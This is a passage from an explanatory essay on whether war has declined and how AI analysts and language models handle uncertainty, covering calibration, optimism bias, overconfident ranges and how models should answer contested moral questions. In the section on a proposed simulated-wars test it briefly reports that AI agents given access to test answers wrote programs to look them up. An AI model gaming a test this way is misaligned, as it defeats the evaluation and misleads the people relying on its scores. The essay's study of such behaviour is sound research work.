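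Reporting all the results would also make it harder to pick a convenient one. Even if nothing about war had changed, about 5 per cent of the 96 tests, or five, would be significant by chance on average. Someone who wanted to show a decline, or an increase, could search for one of these and report it alone. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that AI could make this easier by producing many results to choose from. The researcher should therefore fix the list of analyses before seeing any results, and publish the code and prompts along with all the results.

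Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. If t is the reported result, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t)

If only two of the 96 analyses found a decline at least as large as the one reported, m would be 2 × 2/96, or about 0.04. In the human immigration study, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected if people had reported typical results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But about 20 per cent of the human analyses used kinds of statistical model that the AI agents had not tried, so some may have been unusual for legitimate reasons. A low m-value therefore doesn't prove that a method was wrong, though it is a reason to ask why the analyst chose it.

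The share of analyses that find a decline depends on which analyses the researcher includes, so it is not the probability that war has declined. In the invented example, the share is 44 per cent. If the researcher added a second way of adjusting for population, and it gave the same results as the first, there would be 144 analyses, and 74 of them, or 51 per cent, would find a decline. The share would rise without any new evidence about war. *Agentic Path Maps* notes that there is no single correct set of analyses, and that adding badly justified ones can hide a real effect.

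The analyses also reuse many of the same wars, so their results are not independent. Many of the 54 results without a significant decline might reflect a lack of data, especially when the analysis includes only wars with at least 100,000 deaths. The researcher should therefore report the estimated change and its uncertainty for every analysis, not just whether it was significant.

Some errors would go undetected even if all 96 analyses agreed. If both datasets omitted the same wars, so would every analysis. A thousand copies of one model could also agree because they share a tendency, so their agreement should not count as a thousand independent results.

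Using models from several companies helps only to a degree. When another company's model repeated Gao and Xiao's ten assessments, it reached the same overall verdict on six. Models can also overlook the same alternative methods. In an earlier study, 58 per cent of human teams answering similar market questions measured trends as relative changes from one period to the next. None of the 150 Claude agents did so, although the wording of their instructions may have steered them away from it.

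## Are AI estimates slanted or overconfident?

An AI analyst can choose sound methods and still misjudge the results. Its estimates may have a directional bias, such as showing improvement too often. It may also be overconfident, giving ranges so narrow that the true value falls outside them more often than its stated confidence implies. Researchers have to compare many answers to tell which error is responsible, because a single wrong answer could come from either.

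### How a calibrated model can still lean

Suppose a researcher uses a model to classify 200 historical trends, half of them improvements and half deteriorations. The model labels each trend as one or the other, always with 80 per cent confidence.

| What really happened | Model answers "better" | Model answers "worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 improvements | 95 | 5 |
| 100 deteriorations | 35 | 65 |

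The model is right 160 times out of 200, which matches its stated confidence of 80 per cent, so it is perfectly calibrated. But 35 of its 40 mistakes make history look better than it was, so a tally of its answers would show 130 improvements instead of 100.

The usual scores would not show this slant. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share that were right, and average the sizes of those gaps. Here the result is zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.16, and it would be the same if the 40 mistakes were split evenly between the two directions.

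ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, also report a calibration gap that keeps its sign: average confidence minus the share of right answers. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. In the example this gap is zero too, because it concerns whether the model is right, not whether its mistakes are hopeful. To find a lean, a researcher has to score the improvements and the deteriorations separately.

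Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model whose confidence never changes, like the one in the example, can get a perfect score for calibration error while giving the user no clue about which answers to doubt. Three small models they examined came close to constant confidence, repeatedly stating a few high values even when they were wrong. The models stated less than 50 per cent confidence in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers.

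### Asking about success, then about failure

Where nobody knows the true probability, researchers can still check whether a model's answers to opposite questions fit together. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, public policies, health habits and everyday plans. For each one, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. They scored each pair with a formula they call Skew:

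Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In one scenario, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 per cent chance of passing an exam. When asked about failure, it gave a 20 per cent chance, which implies an 80 per cent chance of passing. The skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which counts as pessimistic. However, GPT-5.4's average skew over all 60 scenarios was +10.0, which counts as optimistic.

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic on average. When a scenario stated the probability, such as a graduate programme admitting 25 per cent of applicants, every model repeated the figure and Skew was zero. The inconsistency therefore appears when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

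Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, which helped only a little. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its Skew. That fraction is rough because they compared a change in the average estimate with Skew, which combines two estimates. They did not try the warning on other models.

The score is also weak evidence that a model is "optimistic". The formula can be rewritten as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that answers 70 for success and 40 for failure scores +10, and so does one that answers 40 for success and 70 for failure, although most people would call the second one pessimistic. A positive score shows only that the model gives high probabilities to whatever the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama published separate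 averages for success and failure for six models, but these come from a smaller pilot whose scores differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
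| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success on average. They may still have underestimated the chance of failure, but these scenarios have no true answers to compare the ratings with.

The experiment's scenarios all concern everyday plans with unknown outcomes, so it is an open question whether the same habit carries over to historical trends. If it does, a model will give too high a figure when asked how likely it is that war has declined, and also when asked how likely it is that war has not declined. A user who asks only one of these questions would get support for whichever possibility they named.

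The size of the inconsistency depends on how developers train a model. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. The wording of a scenario also affected estimates. Adding one favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. This happened without a persona, unlike the slant in the experiments with AI analysts. Some movement is reasonable, since a founder's experience is relevant to whether a business succeeds, but a user's choice of background detail could also shift an answer about history.

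### People who think that morality is declining

People's own judgments of moral trends lean towards decline. For *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed, which pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said it had declined, and this pessimism was about as common in recent surveys as in early ones. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

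The two psychologists then looked for signs of a real decline. They found 107 questions about present behaviour that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers barely changed over time. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in responses.

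Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases produce the illusion of moral decline. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know personally or times they can't remember. Both predictions held. Participants thought that the individuals they knew had become kinder and more honest between 2005 and 2020. They also saw no decline before they were born. On a seven-point scale, they rated people 20 years before their birth at 5.14, people in their birth year at 5.13, and people in 2021 at 4.27. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that these results fit their explanation but don't prove it.

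The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* (Astral Codex Ten) that most of the study's repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. He also doubts its measure of change. The share of Americans who find others trustworthy fell from about 45 to about 30 per cent over fifty years, but this is negligible by the study's measure because the survey year explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation in answers.

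He was unsure of the statistics, but the arithmetic supports him. People disagree so much in any single year that even a steady 15-point fall explains only about 0.8 per cent of the differences between individual answers. A threshold of 1 per cent would therefore miss a change that most people would consider large.

Alexander's other main complaint was that the surveys leave out sex, religion, hard work and patriotism, so people may be right that morality has declined by the standards they grew up with. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, he conceded that Mastroianni had already answered the point about omitted topics. Mastroianni explains on his blog, Experimental History, that the study left out issues on which people might reasonably disagree about what is good. That makes it a fairer test of beliefs about kindness and honesty, but Alexander's explanation could still be right for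 people who mean something broader by "morality".

Later evidence is mixed. A replication by Clearer Thinking again found that more conservative participants perceived more decline. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* combines many earlier studies and finds that empathy fell between 2009 and 2019, which is some evidence of a real decline. But it covers only Chinese students over one decade, and falling empathy doesn't necessarily mean that people treat one another worse.

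The evidence that people believe in moral decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that everyday morality has stayed the same. Models learn from text written by people who believe in moral decline, and could absorb that belief. But they could also learn the opposite from popular books about progress. A test of exam results and business plans can't show which influence is stronger.

Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that murder, slavery and conquest have declined over the last few centuries. They treat everyday kindness as a separate matter, for which no comparable records exist. A model that used homicide rates to answer a question about honesty would be relying on the wrong evidence, even if its estimates were unbiased.

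### Ranges that leave out the truth

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer was a power of ten, about 10 to the power 13 for the pennies, so a model only had to get the number of zeros right. Models were asked for a range that they were 99 per cent sure contained the answer. On average, the ranges contained it about 65 per cent of the time.

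Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when the target was 90 per cent, 59 per cent when it was 95, and 64 per cent when it was 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if its estimates drew on only part of the range of possible answers and left out the extremes. This hypothesis would explain why the ranges did not improve. The main models tested were small and are now old, so the 65 per cent figure may not apply to current ones.

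*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked larger models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, to estimate 178 averages from data on salaries, company finance and health. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. The researchers chose such combinations at random, so the answers were unlikely to appear in the training text. Each model gave a probability distribution for each average instead of a single number.

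On average, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one calculated from five randomly chosen records, but this varied a great deal by subject. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than one calculated from a random sample.

| Records in the sample | Salaries (%) | Company finance (%) | Health (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0 | 50.8 | 74.3 |
| 30 | 8.7 | 50.8 | 37.8 |

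For salaries and health, the larger sample beat the model more often, as expected. For company finance, sample size made no difference. One likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums, so an average of thirty companies can be nearly as misleading as an average of five. The average size of a war is unstable for the same reason.

The models were also badly overconfident about company finance. Even for the best models, the range had to extend three standard deviations either side of the estimate to contain 80 per cent of the true values. About 1.3 would have been enough if the models' uncertainty had been accurate and followed a bell curve. But the models were underconfident about salaries, so widening every range would have made those answers worse.

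All the models Renda and colleagues tested tended to guess too high. This bias can make an age look worse, if the estimate is of a death toll, or better, if it is of income. Like source bias, it would distort a trend mainly if it varied over time. A model that exaggerated death tolls more for distant centuries, for which it has less data, would create a false decline in deaths. The study did not test historical figures, and its models are no longer current.

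### Newer models and unknowable facts

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including stronger ones, and the results are better. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some require mental arithmetic, spatial reasoning or the exact wording of a book. Fifty have answers that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better.

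Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer at 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. The human score comes from only one person, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

On the unknowable questions, the best models were underconfident. They usually gave 25 per cent as their confidence, as someone with no information should, but they chose the right option more often than that. This is encouraging, because it shows that a model can report low confidence when it is guessing. But these questions were an easy test, because with four options, 25 per cent is the obvious way to express ignorance. A question about whether the risk of war has fallen has no such default, and nobody knows the answer, whereas somebody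 knows the colour of the kiosk.

Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. It is also one of the two models that Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic. Both results could simply mean that Opus 4.6 tends to state low probabilities.

In all these tests, researchers know at most whether an answer was right, not what probability a perfect reasoner would have given. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by inventing the worlds its questions are about. In one, a program creates scientific papers with hidden qualities, and a fixed rule decides which ones a conference accepts. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of a paper's qualities. If 100 equally likely papers would produce the same memo, and 86 of them would be accepted, the correct probability of acceptance is exactly 86 per cent.

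The score, KL divergence, is zero when the stated probability is correct and grows as it moves away from the correct value. If the correct answer is 86 per cent, an answer of 95 per cent scores about 0.06 and an answer of 50 per cent scores about 0.29. The researchers gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, then asked about new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the conference papers, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in two other worlds, one about companies defaulting on debt and one about an AI leaking a secret.

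More evidence did not always help. As the number of examples from the conference rose from none to 50, the average error of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, increased from 0.199 to 0.411. The conference in this world accepts about 24 per cent of papers. Based on Dai and colleagues' figures, ignoring the memos and always answering 24 per cent would have given an average error of about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with 50 examples. Luna improved with more examples in the company debt world, so the effect is not general, but a researcher can't assume that a longer list of past wars will make a model's probabilities more accurate.

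### Why wars are a harder case

Good calibration on exam results or salaries may not carry over to wars, because a calibration test measures how often a range misses the truth, not by how much. The size of the miss hardly matters for most ordinary quantities. If one adult in a hundred is taller than a model's upper limit, that person will usually exceed it by a few centimetres.

Suppose instead that one war in a hundred exceeds the upper limit. Under the power law that Clauset fitted to the larger wars between states, such a war would have about a 30 per cent chance of killing at least ten times as many people as the limit, and about a 9 per cent chance of killing at least a hundred times as many. The limit would hold for 99 wars out of 100, matching the model's stated confidence, but the one war that exceeded it could kill more people than the other 99 together.

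Researchers can widen ranges that have proved too narrow, and Epstein and colleagues did so with a method called conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers, measured how far each answer lay outside the model's range, and put these distances in order. With n past questions and a target of 99 per cent, the method widens every new range, at both ends, by the distance whose place in that order is:

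0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up

With 500 past questions, the correction is the 496th smallest distance. The corrected ranges contained about 99 per cent of the answers to new questions of the same kind, but they can be much wider than the original ranges. For example, a correction of three powers of ten would turn a range of 10,000 to 1 million into one of 10 to 1 billion.

Clauset's list of wars is too short for this method to guarantee 99 per cent. The method needs the 96th distance (0.99 × 96, rounded up), but the list has only 95 wars, so no finite widening is enough. A researcher would need at least 99 past wars, or would have to accept a lower target, which leaves out the rare wars that account for most deaths.

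Even with more past wars, the guarantee would hold only if new cases resemble old ones, in the sense that the order in which they arrive carries no information. That is a reasonable assumption for trivia questions, but for wars it means assuming that nothing changed in 1945 or 1950, which is the point in dispute. Ranges corrected on older wars will be too wide if wars have become less deadly, and too narrow if nuclear weapons have made the worst wars deadlier. A correction taken from another subject would be no safer, since the models in the study of salaries and company finance erred in one direction on salaries and in the opposite direction on company finance.

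### A proposed test with simulated wars

Researchers could adapt the invented worlds of Dai and colleagues to measure both slant and overconfidence on questions about war. The study described below is only a proposal.

A program would generate thousands of imaginary histories, each listing wars and their death tolls, with the tolls drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Large wars would begin at random, at an average rate of ten per period. Halfway through, the rate would halve in a third of the histories, stay the same in another third and double in the rest. The researcher would explain these rules to the model, show it one history at a time and ask how likely each of the three possibilities was.

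The correct answers follow from the formula for counts of random events. The table gives them for four possible numbers of large wars in the second period.

| Large wars in the second period | Rate halved (%) | Rate unchanged (%) | Rate doubled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 18 | under 1 |
| 7 | 54 | 46 | under 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 84 | 4 |
| 15 | under 1 | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a model is shown seven large wars and gives a 70 per cent chance that the rate halved, which is 16 points too high. Shown 15 large wars, it gives a 45 per cent chance that the rate doubled, which is 15 points too low. Together, these errors suggest an optimistic slant. A second model gives the same first estimate but a 75 per cent chance of doubling, which is 15 points too high. It overstates both changes by about the same amount, so it has no slant, but it is too quick to infer a trend from random variation. A score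 that ignored the direction of the errors would rate the two models almost the same.

The researcher could then relabel the same numbers as, for example, factory faults or orders for a popular product. If the slant appeared only when the numbers stood for wars, the cause would be the subject rather than the model's grasp of statistics. Invented names and dates would stop the model from repeating what it had read about a real century. The researcher would also have to prevent the model from accessing the answers. When Dai and colleagues gave AI agents access to the test answers, the agents often wrote programs that looked them up.

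A second part would compare the model's 90 per cent range for the number of war deaths in the next fifty years with the correct range, which the program would find by continuing each history 10,000 times. The researcher would repeat this with histories in which no war is much larger than the rest, and work out a correction from those. If the argument about fat tails is right, the correction would work for new histories of the same kind but fail for histories with a few enormous wars.

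A model that passed would have shown that it can draw the right conclusion when it knows how common each kind of history is, but nobody knows that in the real dispute. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons and trade were likely to reduce war and someone who thinks people never change should reach different probabilities from the same list of wars.

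## How should a model answer when the evidence is uncertain and the question is moral?

A model can help people who start with different beliefs about war by working out how much the same list of wars should change each person's mind.

As an illustration, suppose we would expect 8.5 large wars in a period if the rate had not changed and 4.25 if it had halved, and that five occur. These are roughly the numbers on Clauset's list for 1940 to 2003. By the formula for counts of random events, five wars are about 2.2 times as likely at the halved rate:

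(4.25 / 8.5)⁵ × e^(8.5 − 4.25) ≈ 2.2

To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this factor, which is 2.2 here. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and should move to 2.2 to 1, or about 69 per cent confidence that the rate halved. Someone who gave the halving only a 20 per cent chance started with odds of 1 to 4 and should move to 2.2 to 4, or about 35 per cent. Both have read the evidence correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different odds.

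The factor also depends on which years set the expected number of wars and on how large a fall is considered. The figure of 8.5 comes from the average rate over the whole list, including the quiet years in question. The years before 1940 alone imply about 10.4 wars, which raises the factor to about 5.7 and the two people's confidence to 85 and 59 per cent, but that calculation treats a rate estimated from nineteen wars as exact. With the original 8.5, a fall of a quarter fits the five wars almost as well as a halving, at about 2.0 to 1 against no change. The 69 per cent is therefore the probability that the rate halved, for someone who considers only a halving or no change, and not the probability that war has declined.

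### Estimates, surveys and conditions

A model that has done this calculation could answer the user's question by reporting the result as its best estimate. A number is more precise than "probably", which might mean 55 per cent or 95, and researchers can check stated probabilities against the truth wherever they know it. An estimate of 69 per cent also avoids false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

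Estimates carry a risk of false certainty, a term Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, use for claiming too much when the evidence is missing or vague. They use "false uncertainty" for claiming too little when it is clear. Giving a modest probability can still be false certainty if the claim has no fixed meaning. "There is a 69 per cent chance that humanity has become morally better" would hide a choice of moral standard, because two people could agree about every death since 1300 and still disagree about whether humanity had become morally better.

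Many people would rather have a model describe the main views and let the user choose. A popular model talks to so many people that even a slight lean could push large numbers of them the same way, and later models would learn from what those people wrote. On a moral question, the user may also be as good a judge as the model. But a summary of views easily becomes false balance. "Some scholars think violence has declined and others disagree" is true but omits that the case for a fall in English homicide since 1560 is much stronger than the case for a lasting fall in war. The model also chooses which views to include and how much space to give each, and a reader can't easily challenge those choices.

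A conditional answer shows which measure or value leads to which conclusion. For example, if you compare wars before and after 1950 by deaths relative to world population, large wars have become a smaller share of all wars, but the evidence for this is unconvincing if you use total deaths. The reader can then see what the disagreement is about. However, a model could list conditions almost without end, or treat them as equally good when only one fits the question. For someone who asks about an average person's risk of dying in battle, the relevant measure is deaths per head.

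When an answer depends on a matter of fact, such as whether medieval clerks missed half of all killings, the model should say how likely it is. Nobody can assign a similar probability to the claim that animals matter morally without first taking a position in ethics. The most defensible policy is therefore to give probabilities for disputed facts and to say how the conclusion depends on the choice of measures and values. Where nearly all the evidence points one way, the model should just state the fact.

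### How sure is sure enough?

That policy leaves open how strong the evidence must be before a model states a claim without qualification. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug has no lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

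A simple formula shows how this works. If wrongly asserting a claim would cost A, and wrongly failing to assert it would cost B, a person who wants to minimise the expected cost should assert it when its probability is above:

A / (A + B)

Suppose two users both accept the 69 per cent probability that the rate of large wars has halved. One is writing a textbook and thinks that wrongly assuming a decline would be as bad as wrongly ignoring one, so her threshold is 50 per cent and she writes that the rate has fallen. The other advises a government on whether to cut its spending on preventing wars. He thinks the first mistake would be nine times as bad as the second, so his threshold is 90 per cent and he does not assume a decline.

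The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave other people to decide what to do. This reply suits AI models well, because the same model serves both the textbook writer and the adviser, often with no indication of which one is asking. Using one threshold for accepting a claim would impose the developer's view of which mistakes matter most on everybody.

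Rudner had anticipated the reply. In his view, someone who reports a probability of 69 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 69 per cent is the right figure, and has to decide how much checking that hypothesis deserves. Jeffrey thought having a degree of confidence was different from accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence. Jeffrey may be right about belief in general, but a model that gives a user 69 per cent rather than 85 has still chosen one baseline over another.

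Heather Douglas gives a concrete example of this problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Experts disagreed about the borderline slides. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risks exaggerating the danger of dioxin, while leaving them out risks underestimating it. Someone has to make this choice before calculating a probability, so reporting the probability does not let the reader make that choice. An AI analyst faces a similar choice when it decides whether a blank in a historical database means peace or missing records.

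Jeffrey's advice is still good for a model, but when an earlier choice greatly affects the probability, the model should also state that choice and give the result under the main alternative. It can't do this for every decision in a long analysis, so it will have to judge which ones matter.

Developers could also use inductive risk as an excuse to slant a model's answers. A developer who feared that belief in a long peace would make people complacent might train a model to deny any decline in war. In her later work, Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence we demand but may not replace evidence. On this view, a developer could require strong evidence before a model reports that war has declined, but could not have it understate the evidence it has.

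### What the current rules ask for

Developers have begun to publish rules on some of these choices. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, and announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

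These values favour reporting uncertainty and leaving moral choices to the user. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new Spec that warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". The passage concerns how a model should interpret instructions, but the same objection applies to a model that privately picks a moral standard and reports only the verdict. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This limits their use for a question as difficult as whether humanity has improved.

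Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty" as separate rules in an earlier version of the Spec. The rule on uncertainty was only a guideline, the weakest level. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This clarification is relevant when someone asks why violence has declined without first establishing that it has.

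In *Claude's Constitution*, which contains the rules for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest, which includes being truthful and calibrated, as Mowshowitz reports in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. On contested political and social questions, Claude should show "professional reticence" and present balanced perspectives without advocating one, according to an article on the legal affairs site Lawfare. Claude can meet both requirements if it is reticent about the moral verdict and calibrated about the trend. If it were also reticent about homicide in Kent, it would give the user a false balance.

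The Lawfare article also points out that this reticence comes from political liberalism, a tradition of seeking principles that people with different moral outlooks can share. A model that declines to say whether humanity has improved is therefore still applying a value judgment, about its proper role in public life. That judgment seems reasonable for a product that people of every outlook use, but the model should be willing to explain it. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour might not always match it, so the rules are better evidence of what the company wants than of what its models do.

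*Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only models built according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

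A conditional moral verdict seems to satisfy both principles, because the user can see which standard leads to which conclusion. But someone still has to decide what counts as ideology, and the order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive one that includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how much those concepts explain, and a full answer about moral progress in the United States might have to discuss them. A cautious company could respond by making its model avoid the subject, which would serve neither accuracy nor neutrality.

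The guidance for carrying out the order, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It will expire in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy, and for a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask, but are not required to, what instructions a model has for questions where the evidence is missing, conflicting or open to interpretation, and how its scores on ambiguous questions compare with those on straightforward ones. That comparison would reveal a good deal about how the model handles uncertainty.

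Another Lawfare article doubts that agencies can enforce the standard, because a model's answers vary randomly. One good answer proves little, but an agency could ask the same question many times and in many wordings. The article's claim that models have no way to tell whether something is true is less convincing, because many can now search for sources or run calculations, though they may do either badly.

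### What models do with missing and conflicting evidence

Peters and colleagues tested whether models' confidence follows the evidence. They gave Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a passage describing a party's position on an issue in the 2025 German or Dutch election, and asked each model what the party thought. In other versions, they removed the passage, made it vague, or added a conflicting one adapted from another party. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, impartial and suitably confident. The table gives the average combined scores for Germany.

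| Evidence supplied | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Clear passage | 97 |
| No relevant passage | 86 |
| Vague passage | 85 |
| Conflicting passages | 80 |

The models averaged 98 per cent on the impartiality part of the test but only 85 per cent on matching their confidence to the evidence, so an answer can sound neutral and still be far too confident.

When there was no relevant passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen generally acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but then often answered from memory. Claude's answers from memory were right 93 per cent of the time, and Qwen's 79 per cent. Peters and colleagues count these answers as failures, which seems harsh for a general chatbot, since a user might welcome a remembered answer with a clear warning. Answering from memory is worse in an AI analyst, because the user expects the conclusion to come from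 the data.

Models had the most trouble with conflicting passages. In the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first, while Claude mentioned both without fully describing either. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch test. With newer parties, models typically merged the two passages into a single position. A model that merged two conflicting datasets on wars in this way might report a trend that neither shows. The test is only a rough guide to how models would handle such data, because no human checked the grading and the researchers collected just one answer to most questions.

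### When hedging takes sides

A model describing two views can also favour one by expressing more doubt about the other. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. An AI judge rated how heavily each passage hedged, from 1 to 5. Passages against a position averaged 0.43 points higher than passages for it, and they averaged higher in every language.

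The judge rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs as uneven. Among these, the model helped the side in favour 11.5 times as often as the side against. The problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change. The side in favour was whatever the prompt named, including "defense operations" and "security measures" as well as "environmental policies", so this is not a simple political lean. Models that Cho and Koshiyama tested tended to give high probabilities to whatever a question mentioned. The two tendencies may be related, though neither study tested this.

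Extra hedging is sometimes justified because one side may have a weaker case. The models were also arguing a side on request and might hedge differently when answering a question. Nobody checked the AI judge's ratings against human ratings. Two other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs but agreed on the worst topics and the direction of the gap.

Amayuelas and colleagues also asked for neutral passages and measured where these fell between the model's own arguments for and against. About 88 per cent of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, from differently worded prompts. One neutral answer about the decline of war would therefore reveal little about how the model usually treats the subject. A researcher would need to try many wordings of the prompt, and should ask for the case that war has declined as often as the case that it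 hasn't.

A user's doubts can also affect the answer. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that none of three small open models shifted to false balance when users doubted the science of climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen2.5 7B asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B's answers barely changed.

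This steadiness did not extend to every subject. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted myths about climate change more firmly but myths about vaccines slightly less firmly. In five-turn conversations about climate change in which the user grew steadily more sceptical, it corrected myths more strongly but stated basic facts less firmly. Cheon also used a simple classifier to examine the models' internal activity. It perfectly separated neutral from strongly sceptical conversations in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72 per cent of the time in Mistral. Mistral may have stayed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

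All three models are old and small, and each subject has a strong scientific consensus, unlike the question of war. The results still suggest a useful test, which is to check whether a model gives the same probability to doubtful and convinced users. It should, because a user's scepticism adds no evidence about war. The model can explain itself more fully to a doubtful user, but it shouldn't raise its confidence to win the argument.

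### Does admitting doubt put readers off?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that readers who were told how uncertain a figure was noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. The five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and used figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Most of the loss of trust came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. These results are relevant to developers who might worry that users will stop trusting a model that admits uncertainty.

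In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. But if a model attached the same phrase to every answer, readers couldn't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

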